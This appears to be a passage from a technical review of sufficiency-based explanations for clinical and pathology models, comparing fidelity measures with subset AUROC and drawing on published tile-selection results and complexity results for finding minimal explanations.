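The gap between the model's predictions on the subset and on the full input can grow as inputs are added, though it must be zero once all of them are included. Li and Su (2026) tested this in *GCE-MIL* using BRACS, a public collection of breast slides in seven categories of lesion. They ran an attention model, ABMIL, on 8, 16 or 32 tiles and measured the average drop in probability from the full slide. They chose the tiles by a search for sufficient sets, by highest attention, or at random.

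| Tiles kept | Search | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.077 | 0.176 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.173 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.088 | 0.134 |

When tiles are chosen by attention, 32 do worse than 8. The dip and rise are about as large as the variation between cross-validation folds, roughly 0.02, so they could be chance. Still, the table shows no visible benefit from using four times as many high-attention tiles. The search does far better at every size, partly because Li and Su count a set as sufficient only if it keeps the predicted class and lowers the probability by at most 0.05.

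It is easy to see how an attention curve could go up and down. Attention measures how much weight a tile gets, and a tile with a lot of weight can pull the prediction either way. Take a model that averages tile scores by attention:

- tile A has 30% of the attention and a score of 0.75;
- tile B has 20% and a score of 0.20;
- the other tiles share 50% and score 0.95 each.

The model predicts 0.74 for the full slide and 0.75 for tile A alone, an almost perfect match. Adding B, the tile with the next-highest attention, lowers the prediction to 0.53 because the two tiles now share all the attention weight. The difference from the full-slide prediction grows from 0.01 to 0.21, then shrinks again as the other tiles are added back.

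Fidelity can fall as the subset grows even when we average over plausible values. For example, suppose an alarm goes off if a patient has a fever or a raised white-cell count, each of which occurs independently in half of all patients. One patient has a fever and a normal count, so the alarm goes off. If we fix nothing, 75% of the possible completions set it off. If we fix only the normal count, 50% do, because a normal count makes an alarm less likely. Adding a true fact about the patient therefore lowers the same-decision probability from 0.75 to 0.50.

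*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that if the same inputs are selected for every case, adding an input never lowers the fidelity averaged over all cases. In the alarm example, the average over all patients rises from 0.625 with nothing fixed to 0.75 with the count fixed. So a hospital that selects the same ten columns of a table for all its patients can add an eleventh without lowering average fidelity. This guarantee does not extend to a selector that picks different inputs for each patient.

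Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, study linear models that add up weighted yes-or-no inputs and compare the total with a threshold. They treat every missing input as a fair coin flip. Under this assumption, adding inputs in order of how strongly they support the decision never lowers the same-decision probability, even for a single case. In their example with five inputs, the probability is 0.25 with no inputs, 0.50 with one, 0.875 with two, and 1 with three or more.

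### Several sufficient subsets in one slide

Li and Su also counted how many non-overlapping sufficient sets each BRACS slide contains. With eight tiles per set, their search found an average of 2.23 sets per slide, with at least two on 73% of slides and at least three on 50%. The 73% figure varies by about 13 percentage points between folds. The basic result does not depend on their search, since taking tiles in order of attention gave 2.10 sets per slide. Choosing tiles at random gave only 0.07.

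With 32 tiles per set, the search found an average of 1.37 sets per slide, and only 29% of slides had two or more. The tissue that supports the prediction probably runs out sooner when sets are larger.

Because of this redundancy, tiles that are sufficient for a prediction are often not necessary for it. Removing the search's first set of eight tiles lowered the probability by only 0.08 on average. Lung slides can be even more redundant. In *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, TransMIL needs about seven tiles from its own ranking to reach 0.90, counting only the slides that reach it. But deleting the top 256 tiles in that ranking, out of at most 1,024, lowers the probability of the true class by just 0.001. The same deletion lowers it by 0.116 with ABMIL, whose ranking did best in this test.

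Two selectors can therefore pick completely different tiles and both reproduce the model's prediction. In a stability test, Li and Su found that the top-attention sets from different random seeds had a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 (the number of shared tiles divided by the number of distinct tiles across both sets). Two sets of eight with that overlap share only four tiles. Low overlap is a problem for a pathologist who wants a stable answer, but it is not evidence of low fidelity, which has to be measured by running the model on each set.

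When readers need to know where else the evidence lies, showing several disjoint sets, as Carter and colleagues' search does, seems better than showing only the best one.

### How much a better selector can save

A slide model often comes with its own ranking of tiles, such as its attention scores. Would a trained selector get by with fewer? *Are Compact Rationales Free?* measures this with the *Selection Headroom Index* (SHI):

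SHI = (MSK with the model's own ranking − MSK with FOCI) / MSK with the model's own ranking

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. An SHI of 0.5 means FOCI needs half as many tiles, and a negative value means it needs more. These are the results for seven models, at a threshold of 0.90:

| Model | Type | Lung | Breast | Prostate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | transformer | 0.562 | 0.317 | 0.357 | 0.412 |
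| ACMIL | several attention branches | 0.705 | 0.337 | 0.354 | 0.465 |
| ABMIL | attention pooling | 0.425 | −1.914 | −0.319 | −0.603 |
| CLAM-SB | attention pooling | 0.248 | −2.542 | 0.016 | −0.760 |
| AttriMIL | attribution-based | 0.327 | −0.931 | −0.336 | −0.313 |
| ASMIL | hard selection | −2.055 | 0.191 | −1.441 | −1.102 |
| MHIM-MIL | hard instance mining | −0.309 | −0.229 | −0.179 | −0.239 |

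FOCI saves tiles on all three datasets for TransMIL and ACMIL. For the attention-pooling and attribution-based models, it does so on lung slides but mostly not on the other datasets. ASMIL and MHIM-MIL already select tiles during training, and the paper attributes their negative values to a conflict between that selection and FOCI's.

The large negative values look worse than they are because the index divides the change in tile count by the original count. On breast slides, CLAM-SB's own ranking needs 1.17 tiles and FOCI needs 4.16. Those three extra tiles hardly matter to anyone looking at them, but the index is −2.54. On prostate slides, ASMIL goes from 11.2 tiles to 27.4. These sixteen extra tiles are a much bigger failure, but the index is only −1.44.

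When the baseline is close to one tile, the index can't rise far above zero. CLAM-SB's baseline on breast slides is 1.17 tiles, so a perfect selector that needed one tile on every slide would score (1.17 − 1) / 1.17, or 0.15, while a bad one could score below −100. CLAM-SB's mean of −0.76 is negative only because of the breast slides, since its other two values are positive. ASMIL scores −2.06 on lung slides for the same reason, as its baseline there is 1.36 tiles.

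SHI has the same weakness as MSK. On prostate slides, FOCI raises ABMIL's MSK from 4.1 to 5.4, which makes SHI negative, but it also raises Reach from 90.5% to 94.6%. The additional slides are probably hard ones that need many tiles, so SHI may be penalizing FOCI for succeeding on them.

TransMIL has no attention score of its own for ranking tiles, so the paper's baseline ranks them by how closely their internal representations match the model's summary of the slide. Some of the apparent headroom in TransMIL's positive values may come from this baseline being weak.

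The paper recommends reading the index together with the raw tile counts. A log ratio of the two MSKs would also help, because halving and doubling the number of tiles would change it by equal amounts in opposite directions.

### The smallest possible subset

MSK is the smallest number of tiles, taken in order from the top of one ranking, that is sufficient. A set chosen differently might be sufficient with far fewer tiles. On the earlier lung slide, FOCI needed 103 tiles, which the paper attributes to the slide's complexity rather than to a failure of the ranking. That may be true, but an MSK of 103 proves only that those 103 tiles are enough.

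"Smallest" can mean two things:

- A sufficient set is *subset-minimal* if no smaller set inside it is sufficient.
- It is *cardinally minimal*, or smallest possible, if no sufficient set anywhere has fewer inputs.

In the restaurant review from the first section, "delicious" and "never disappoints" are both subset-minimal, but only "delicious" is the smallest possible subset. "Never disappoints" is subset-minimal because neither of its words is enough alone.

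Definitions of sufficiency also vary. *Strict* sufficiency requires every possible completion to keep the predicted class. *Probabilistic* sufficiency requires at least a share δ of the completions to keep it, which sets a lower limit on the same-decision probability.

A probabilistic explanation can be much smaller than a strict one. Subercaseaux and colleagues give a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the model outputs "yes" if the total is at least 1,250. When every input is "yes", a strict explanation needs 251 inputs, the first and any 250 others. But if the other 999 inputs are set by coin flips, about 500 of them will be "yes" and practically never fewer than 250, so fixing the first input alone preserves the decision with a probability of over 0.999999.

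They also prove that a slight change in δ can change the minimum size by a factor approaching the square root of the number of inputs. The size of the smallest 95% explanation may therefore depend heavily on the exact threshold, so it would be sensible to report the size for a few nearby values of δ.

Minimality is harder to check under probabilistic sufficiency than under strict sufficiency. If removing any single input from a strictly sufficient set breaks it, removing several must break it too, but this doesn't hold for probabilistic sufficiency. For example, a model might take two inputs, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and output yes if both are a or neither is. For the case (a, a), the decision is certain when both inputs are fixed. With one fixed, only 1/3 of completions give the same decision, but with none fixed, 5/9 do. If δ is 0.5, a search that removes one input at a time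 stops at two inputs, although the empty set would pass.

Finding the smallest set is hard for most models. Subercaseaux and colleagues summarize the earlier results:

| Model | Smallest strict set | Smallest probabilistic set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Polynomial time | No exact polynomial-time method unless FP = #P |
| Decision tree | NP-hard | No polynomial-time method unless P = NP; hard even to approximate |
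| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP^PP-hard |

No known method solves NP-hard problems without taking exponential time in the worst case. The complexity classes in the last row are believed to be harder still. Σ₂ᵖ covers searches in which checking each candidate requires another search. Here, each candidate is a subset of inputs, and checking it means searching for a completion that changes the predicted class. With NP^PP, each check requires counting the completions that change the predicted class.

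For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid the difficulty by drawing a target at random from a narrow range around δ instead of using δ exactly. Their method then sorts the inputs by their support for the decision and uses sampling to find how few inputs, taken in order from the start of the list, meet that target. It is efficient and, with high probability, returns the smallest sufficient set for the target it drew. Allowing the same deviation from δ doesn't help for decision trees.

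In 2026, Bassan and colleagues showed that for individual predictions by neural networks and tree ensembles, finding even a *subset-minimal* probabilistic explanation is NP-hard when a fixed dataset supplies the missing values. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a bounded factor of the smallest size, even if that dataset has a single row. However, if one set of inputs has to serve all cases, greedy removal finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time because of the steady curve described earlier.

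In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) find the smallest strict set for a special case, the *neural additive model*. Such a model passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results. The unselected inputs may vary within a given distance of their original values. Suppose the score is 4.5, any score of at least 0 keeps the class, and letting inputs A, B, C and D vary can lower the score by at most 4, 3, 2 and 1. The losses add up, so the best inputs to fix are those with the largest possible losses. Fixing A alone leaves a possible loss of 6, which is too much. Fixing A and B leaves 3, so two inputs are enough. Greedy removal could easily do worse, because if it tries A first, it can let A vary but then has to fix the other three.

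The real method has to bound each loss with a *verifier*, software that proves limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. After sorting the inputs by these bounds, it finds the cutoff by binary search, which takes a number of verifier runs on the full model that grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. The average sizes on three tables of medical and credit data were as follows:

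| Dataset | Smallest possible | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| CREDIT | 3.8 | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 | 15.6 | 9.5 |

Subset-minimal sets can be four times larger than necessary, though on CREDIT a good order made them almost as small as possible. The new method was much faster on Breast Cancer and CREDIT but slower on FICO HELOC, where it took 318 seconds, compared with 146 and 250.

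Testing sufficiency by sampling can produce sets that are too small. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues replaced each verifier run in the same experiments with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the sets shrank to 2.7 inputs on CREDIT and 3.0 on FICO HELOC. The verifier then confirmed only 31% of the CREDIT sets and 25% of the FICO HELOC sets as sufficient, because the sampling had missed values at which the class changed.

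Additive models can't represent interactions, such as a drug that is dangerous only in combination with another. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) add components that depend on several inputs. They prove that this makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, as it is for general networks, even if each component depends on at most a fixed number of inputs.

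They offer two solutions. One is to require that the interactions be sparse and overlap little. The other is a stricter test, *strong sufficiency*, in which a missing input can take a different value in each component. For example, suppose two components share one missing input. If it is 0, they contribute −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the predicted class doesn't change. Under strong sufficiency, the input can be 0 in the first component and 1 in the second, which gives −4, so the set fails the test. Every set that passes is sufficient, but the smallest one that passes may be larger than necessary.

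None of these special cases covers a transformer that combines 6,000 tiles. For such models, a reported minimum is only the smallest set that a particular search found.

### Choosing the size

The simplest choice is a *fixed budget*, such as 32 tiles for every slide. This makes comparisons between selectors fair and gives pathologists a predictable number of tiles to look at, but it is too many for some slides and too few for others. With a fixed share, the number grows with the slide and can become large, since 5% of a 6,000-tile slide is 300 tiles. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* also tries combining the two, selecting 3% of the tiles in its shortlist but at least 16, which gives 30 for a full shortlist of 1,024.

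Using a *per-case threshold* means adding tiles until the subset prediction is within, say, 0.05 of the full-input prediction. This seems the best choice when there is enough compute for the model runs, because it tests fidelity on the case being explained and needs no labels. Since curves can go up and down, a subset may pass only because two errors cancel at that size. Checking a few larger sizes shows whether the match is stable.

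Another approach is to look for the *bend* of the average curve, where extra inputs stop helping. Li and Su chose their budget like this. They trained their selector on BRACS with several budgets and measured macro-F1, an accuracy score averaged over the classes, on the selected tiles alone:

| Budget | Macro-F1 on selected tiles |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.440 |
| 2% | 0.555 |
| 5% | 0.659 |
| 10% | 0.664 |
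| 20% | 0.665 |

The bend is at 5%, the size the paper then uses for all nine of its datasets. The score compares predictions with the true labels, so this isn't strictly a fidelity curve, but the method is the same. A bend shows where the curve flattens, which may be at a poor score. Here the plateau is about 0.66, while the full slides give 0.745. The bend's position can also differ between datasets, and how sharp it looks depends on whether the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

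The last option is *conformal calibration*, which turns a stated fidelity level into a size. It needs a selector that is already fixed and a set of n calibration cases that played no part in training it:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 0.05, and an acceptable failure rate α, such as 10%.
2. For each calibration case, find the smallest k at which the gap is within the tolerance *and stays there* for all larger sizes tested. Such a k always exists if the full input is among the sizes, because its gap is zero.
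3. Sort these n numbers and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it k*.

With 99 calibration slides, k* is the 90th number in the list. If k* is 40, the top 40 tiles of a new slide will reproduce the model's prediction for it to within 0.05 with at least 90% probability. This holds if the new slide comes from the same source as the other 99, because its own number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it exceeds k* at most 10% of the time.

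The "stays there" condition is essential. The example slide at the start of this section first reaches 0.90 with 10 tiles but is back at 0.88 with 20. If we recorded 10 for a confidence threshold of 0.90, and k* came out as 20, the slide would be below the threshold at k* even though the size recorded for it was smaller.

A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration cases, and with exactly 19, k* is the largest k among them. If patients have several slides, one should calibrate on patients, for instance by taking the largest k among each patient's slides. The guarantee is an average over cases, so it may not hold at each hospital separately, and a new scanner could invalidate it.

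A hospital could show k* tiles by default, test each new slide at that size, and add tiles whenever the gap is too large, so it would not have to rely on the guarantee alone.

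## Comparing fidelity with AUROC

Researchers often report a *subset AUROC* as evidence that a subset is sufficient. They run the model on only the selected inputs of every test case and measure how well the resulting probabilities separate positive cases from negative ones. An AUROC of 0.95 on both the full inputs and the subsets doesn't show that the subsets reproduce the model's predictions, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the cases by their true labels. Fidelity compares each subset prediction with the model's prediction on the full inputs.

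### Three small examples

In each example, two patients have the disease and two don't. The arrows run from the full-input prediction to the subset prediction.

| Example | Sick patients | Healthy patients | MAE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezed | 0.90 → 0.60, 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.45, 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.225 | 1 → 1 |
| Swapped | 0.52 → 0.49, 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.51, 0.49 → 0.52 | 0.02 | 1 → 0 |
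| Corrected | 0.80 → 0.80, 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.40, 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.75 → 1 |

In the squeezed example, every probability moves toward 0.5 by 0.15 to 0.30. Both sick patients still score above both healthy ones, so AUROC stays at 1. But a clinic that treats everyone above 0.70 would treat both sick patients if it used the full inputs and neither if it used the subsets. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it stays the same whenever the scores keep their order.

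In the swapped example, no probability changes by more than 0.03, so every subset is within a tolerance of 0.05. But the model's scores for these four patients were so close together that these small errors reverse the order of every pair of one sick and one healthy patient, and AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

The corrected example is the most misleading. On the full inputs, the model wrongly scores a sick patient (0.40) below a healthy one (0.50). On the subsets, it ranks the two correctly, and AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1. AUROC rises only because the model's predictions on the subsets differ from those on the full inputs. Since the model doesn't make the same mistake on the subsets, they can't explain why it made it on the full inputs.

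### How far a small error limits the change

There is still a link between the two measures. Suppose every subset prediction is within e of the full-input prediction, and take two cases a and b with f(a) > f(b). In the worst case, a's probability falls by e and b's rises by e, so

f(a_S) − f(b_S) ≥ f(a) − f(b) − 2e

If the full scores differ by more than 2e, the right-hand side is positive and the order can't change. Only pairs whose full scores differ by at most 2e can switch. Since AUROC is the share of positive–negative pairs in the right order, it follows that

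|subset AUROC − full AUROC| ≤ share of positive–negative pairs at most 2e apart

Pairs that the bound allows to switch don't always do so. In the swapped example, e is 0.03 and no pair is more than 0.03 apart, so the bound allows all four pairs to switch, and they do. In the squeezed example, e is 0.30 and three of the four pairs are at most 0.60 apart, so the bound allows those three to switch, but none does because squeezing the scores keeps them in the same order.

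The bound can be tight when the scores are well spread out. In the five cases used earlier to compare error measures, the largest error was 0.10 and the full-input predictions were 0.92, 0.71, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.08. Only 0.71 and 0.55 are within 0.20 of each other, twice the largest error, so at most one pair could switch order, whatever the true labels are.

The bound depends on the *largest* error, which a low MAE limits only loosely. One validation set in Jung and colleagues' *CHARTER* has 46 lung cancer patients, 6 of whom have a mutation in the EGFR gene. Suppose a model ranks them perfectly, and the subsets reproduce 45 of the 46 predictions exactly. For the remaining patient, who has the mutation, the subset prediction drops from 0.95 to 0.01, below everyone else's. The MAE is only 0.94 / 46, or about 0.02. But this patient belongs to 40 of the 240 positive–negative pairs, so AUROC falls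 from 1 to 0.83.

An error of the same size in a patient without the mutation, from 0.05 to 0.99, would also give an MAE of 0.02, but it would affect at most 6 pairs and lower AUROC by at most 0.025. MAE counts every patient equally, while AUROC gives much more weight to each patient in the rarer class.

A version of the bound that tolerates a few large errors is more useful in practice. Choose a value of e that most cases stay below. A pair can then switch only if its full scores are at most 2e apart or if one of its two cases has an error above e. The change in AUROC is therefore no larger than the sum of

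- the share of positive–negative pairs at most 2e apart,
- the share of positives with an error above e,
- the share of negatives with an error above e.

If these are 3%, 5% and 5%, AUROC can change by at most 0.13. Computing this bound takes no extra model runs. For the EGFR example with a very small e, the sum is 1/6, exactly the amount AUROC fell.

A stand-in model can match the original's AUROC without reproducing its predictions. In an earlier example, the stand-in that halved every probability had exactly the same AUROC as the original.

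### What happens with 32 tiles

*Are Compact Rationales Free?* reports TransMIL's AUROC on 32 tiles per slide, picked either at random or by the trained selector FOCI. The last column is for the paper's adaptive rule, which varies the number of tiles by slide. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Slides | Full shortlist | Random 32 | FOCI 32 | FOCI adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
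| Lung (NSCLC) | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.954 | 0.963 |
| Breast (BRCA) | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.907 |
| Prostate (PANDA) | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.945 | 0.934 |

Because the baseline is the shortlist, the table doesn't show what shortlisting itself cost.

When AUROCs are close to 1, a small difference between them can mean a large relative change in ranking errors. Subtracting an AUROC from 1 gives the share of pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. On lung slides, that share rises from 2.6% to 3.1% with random tiles and to 4.6% with FOCI's tiles. On prostate slides, it rises at least fivefold, from 1.1% to 6.9% with random tiles and to 5.5% with FOCI's.

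The paper says that for both lung and prostate, random tiles already retain much of the full prediction, leaving a selector little to improve. This fits the lung slides but doesn't fit prostate very well, where random tiles lose 0.058, the largest loss in the table. There also seems to be room for a better selection on prostate, because another model, ABMIL, reaches 0.989 on those slides from the 32 tiles it attends to most. That doesn't prove that TransMIL could do the same, but it shows that 32 tiles can contain enough information to rank these slides.

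On breast slides, the adaptive version matches the full shortlist's AUROC of 0.907. It keeps about 30 tiles on average, so the number of tiles can't explain its lead over the fixed version. The adaptive version comes from a separately trained selector, and both results vary by about 0.01 between training runs. In a further test with 16 tiles per slide, AUROC was still 0.906.

The paper uses these results, alongside its other tests, to check whether the selected tiles preserve the model's prediction. But both AUROCs could be 0.907 even if the predictions differ, because the selected tiles could correct the ranking of some pairs of positive and negative slides while reversing about as many that were already correct. Averaging the absolute difference between the two predictions for each slide would show how closely they match, and would require no additional model runs.

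### Why random tiles can beat chosen ones

On lung slides, random tiles did better than FOCI's tiles by 0.015. This difference is about as large as the standard deviation between FOCI's own training runs (0.017), so it could be chance, though random tiles could also really be better.

A model that averages tile scores might be given two slides of 1,000 tiles each. Suspicious-looking tiles score 0.90 and the rest score 0.20. Suspicious tiles make up 60% of the cancer slide and 5% of the healthy slide, so the full slides score 0.62 and 0.235. A selector that picks the 32 highest-scoring tiles gets 0.90 from both slides, so they tie. Thirty-two random tiles give scores close to 0.62 and 0.235, so they nearly always rank the slides correctly, and they also reproduce both predictions better. The slides differ only in how much of the tissue looks suspicious, and picking the highest-scoring tiles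 removes that difference.

A trained selector may also exaggerate errors, which random selection doesn't do. FOCI is trained to select tiles that raise the probability of the true class, but it has no label for a new slide. On a difficult slide, it may select the tiles that support the wrong class and turn a mild error into a confident one.

FOCI's ranking is still useful on lung slides, where it reduces the number of tiles needed by more than half, but AUROC doesn't measure how quickly a selector reaches high confidence.

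When random subsets score about as well as chosen ones, the evidence is so redundant that almost any subset contains some of it, so we can learn little about the selector from a good score.

How likely random tiles are to include tumor depends on the task. If tumor covers half of a slide, the chance that 32 random tiles miss it completely is less than one in four billion. But random tiles can easily miss a small metastasis. *BagShift* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lymph-node slide on which 12 of 1,026 tiles overlap the tumor. A random sample of 128 tiles from that slide would include at least one of the 12 about 80% of the time, and a sample of 32 only about 32% of the time.

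The model predicts 0.728 from the full slide and 0.727 from 128 scattered tiles, including one with tumor. It predicts 0.275 from 128 neighboring tiles with no tumor.

Yuan and colleagues ran the same comparison on whole test sets. On the lymph-node slides, neighboring tiles gave an AUROC 0.197 lower than the same number of scattered tiles. On slides with very small metastases, scattered tiles included some tumor in 52.6% of draws, compared with 10.0% for neighboring tiles. Restricting the model to neighboring tiles lowered AUROC by only about 0.006 when the task was to distinguish two lung cancer subtypes. Part of the difference between the two tasks comes from the set-up, because 128 tiles were a quarter of the largest lung bags but only about 2.5% of a typical lymph-node slide.

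Chosen tiles can also clearly outperform random ones. In *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025), they had a higher AUROC, averaged over many tasks, than all 100 random draws at every size tested. Their lead was 0.074 with five tiles (0.727 against 0.653) and 0.025 with 100 tiles (0.739 against 0.714). Because the lead shrinks as the number of tiles grows, a comparison at a single large size can understate how good a selector is.

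Tables of patient data also contain redundant features. *The impact of feature combinations on machine learning models*, a study of in-hospital deaths, found an AUROC of 0.763 with three features (a motor score, heart rate and creatinine) and 0.759 with one set of ten. The ten features with the lowest importance did nearly as well as the ten with the highest.

### When the decisions change and AUROC barely does

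The pattern in the squeezed example also occurs in real data. On the full lymph-node slides, Yuan and colleagues' model separates very small metastases from normal tissue with an AUROC of 0.985, but at a threshold of 0.5 it detects only 63.7% of them. The model usually ranks these slides above the normal ones, but it gives many of them a probability below 0.5.

They also compared two ways of using several groups of neighboring tiles from one slide. One averages the model's predictions for the groups, and the other pools all the tiles and runs the model once. Pooling raised balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for sick and healthy cases, by 18.8 percentage points. AUROC rose by only 0.014, with an interval that includes zero, so someone looking only at AUROC would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

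*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) found a similar pattern when it removed layers from a model instead of inputs. With a single block of layers left, measures of the model's decisions dropped more than AUROC did, mostly on tasks with several classes. For its clinical comparison, the study applied the full model's threshold to the compressed model. Tests of subsets should also keep the full model's threshold, because choosing a new one for the subset predictions would hide the shift that fidelity is meant to measure.

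### AUROC drops under the name of fidelity

Some studies call a drop in AUROC "fidelity". In *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks*, Feng, Hanna and colleagues (2023) used data from 614 intensive-care stays to predict deaths after a hemorrhagic stroke. They ranked the inputs with several explanation methods and then replaced some of them with random values. Their "Fidelity+" is the drop after replacing the most important inputs, and "Fidelity−", which tests sufficiency, is the drop after replacing the least important ones.

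Helpfully, they report the drop in predicted probability next to the drop in AUROC. These are the changes for Fidelity−:

| Model | Explanation | AUROC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weights | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | SHAP | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Attention model | Attention | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention model | SHAP | −0.01 | −0.07 |

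With SHAP, the predicted probability falls by 0.07 for both logistic regression and the attention model, but AUROC falls by 0.09 for logistic regression and 0.01 for the attention model. By AUROC alone, SHAP's explanations look equally good for the LSTM and the attention model, although the probability changes more than three times as much for the attention model. The true distance may be larger, because these changes are signed, so increases and decreases can cancel.

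Balancing the test set can also change MAE a lot, but it leaves AUROC about the same on average because AUROC compares pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. Only 14% of the original patients died, and Feng and colleagues discarded survivors until the two groups were the same size. If the average error is 0.10 for patients who die and 0.02 for survivors, MAE is 0.06 in the balanced data but 0.031 at the original death rate.

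Other papers use the labels in related ways:

- *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), on predicting students' answers, removes the top-ranked features, retrains the model and treats the loss of AUROC as a measure of faithfulness. Removing one top feature cost 0.034 more than removing a random one on one dataset, where random draws varied by 0.018. The random control is good practice, but the score describes the retrained models and not the original one.
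- Li and Su test sufficiency partly by macro-F1 against the true labels. Keeping only the tiles with the most attention lowers that score by 0.078 on average.
- *TEFM* (2026) calls its selected clinical features faithful partly because of their accuracy, which is 0.747 with 5% of the features, compared with 0.705 for SHAP. With 20% of the features, the two are practically equal at 0.804.
- *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines a "fidelity" as 1 minus the average difference between two sets of AUROCs. It warns that a perfect score does not imply that the underlying labels agree.

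"MAE" can mislead in the same way. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) uses AUROC for classification and MAE for regression, where MAE measures the distance from the *true* value. A paper can therefore report both AUROC and MAE without measuring fidelity.

### Reading the two together

Like MAE, a subset AUROC is high or low only relative to a reference value. The natural reference is the model's AUROC on the full inputs, because a subset AUROC of 0.80 is excellent if the model itself only reaches 0.81.

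| | Subset AUROC close to full | Subset AUROC clearly lower |
|---|---|---|
| **Low MAE** | The subsets reproduce the predictions and nearly all of their order | Many scores are close together, or a few cases in the rarer class have large errors |
| **High MAE** | The subsets keep the order but shift or squeeze the probabilities | The subsets lack evidence the model uses, or the model reacts badly to partial inputs |

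When MAE is low but AUROC is lower, the cause may be changes in the order of close pairs or large errors in a rare class. The share of close pairs and the list of largest errors show which cause applies. Large errors in a rare class matter for explaining individual predictions, while changes in the order of close pairs are mostly harmless because the model barely distinguished those cases.

When the MAE is high but the AUROC is intact, it helps to plot f(x_S) against f(x). If the points lie near a rising curve, one can fit that curve on separate cases and use it to convert subset predictions into estimates of the full-input predictions. The MAE after conversion measures how well the model's full-input prediction can be estimated from its subset prediction. The fidelity error is still the MAE before conversion, because it uses the probabilities the model itself produced.

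When fidelity and AUROC are both poor, a larger subset or a different removal rule may help. If random subsets of the same size score better, the selector is the problem.

A subset AUROC higher than the AUROC with all inputs is suspicious. The discarded inputs may have made the model's predictions worse, which is useful to know, but the selector may also have encoded the answer in which inputs it selected, as when Jethani and colleagues saw 96% accuracy from one selected pixel.

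One can also test whether the subsets preserve the model's ranking by computing AUROC with the model's predicted classes as the labels. If 0.50 counts as positive, this AUROC is 0.75 instead of 1 in the corrected example, so the departure from the model now lowers the score.

### Plotting both against size

Recent clinical studies tend to report one curve or the other. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports sufficiency at five subset sizes for predictions of death in intensive care. When attention selects the inputs, the drop shrinks from 0.091 with 10% of them to 0.021 with 50%. *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data* (2026) finds the smallest number of features that gives each patient the same class as the full model. Some patients well below the threshold need only a few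 features, while others need many more. Outside medicine, *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) measures the absolute shift in predictions when a model keeps only the top-ranked columns of a database.

*Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) has a good design for the random control. It draws 30 random subsets from each of 70 slides at seven sizes, from 50 to 5,000 tiles, and records how much the predicted probability of a complete response changes. However, it divides the change by the full-slide probability, and absolute differences would be easier to compare between patients.

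A plot of both measures needs two panels that share a logarithmic axis for the number of inputs. The upper panel shows MAE for the selector's subsets and for random subsets, with a horizontal line for the best constant. The lower panel shows AUROC for the same subsets, with a horizontal line at the full-input value. At the right-hand end, where the subset contains every input, MAE must be 0 and AUROC must equal the full-input value. If they don't, there is a mistake in the code or in the reference prediction.

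The two curves can flatten at different sizes, as in these made-up results:

| Tiles | MAE | Subset AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| All | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Someone choosing the size by AUROC would stop at 8 tiles, where the predictions are still off by 0.15 on average. For explaining individual predictions, 32 tiles is better, but 8 may be enough if the predictions are only used to rank patients for a second look.

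## Training a selector to find small sufficient subsets

A search such as SIS starts from scratch on every case and can need thousands of model runs. A trained selector learns in advance, from many cases, which inputs tend to be enough to reproduce the model's prediction, then scores all the inputs of a new case in one pass. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, timed both approaches on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. SIS took 262 seconds per image on average, and their trained selector took about a ten-thousandth of a second.

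Training adjusts a selector to minimize the value of a *loss function*. One term of this function rises when the selected subset is insufficient, and another rises with the subset's size. The weights on these terms determine the tradeoff between fidelity and subset size. If the classifier is trained at the same time, these weights also affect its accuracy.

### From scores to a choice

In pathology, the selector is usually a small network that gives each tile i a score a_i. Each tile is then either included in the explanation or left out, for example by keeping only the 32 tiles with the highest scores. Training changes the network in small steps that lower the loss, but a small change to one score usually leaves the top 32 unchanged. The loss then stays the same, so it provides no information about which scores to raise.

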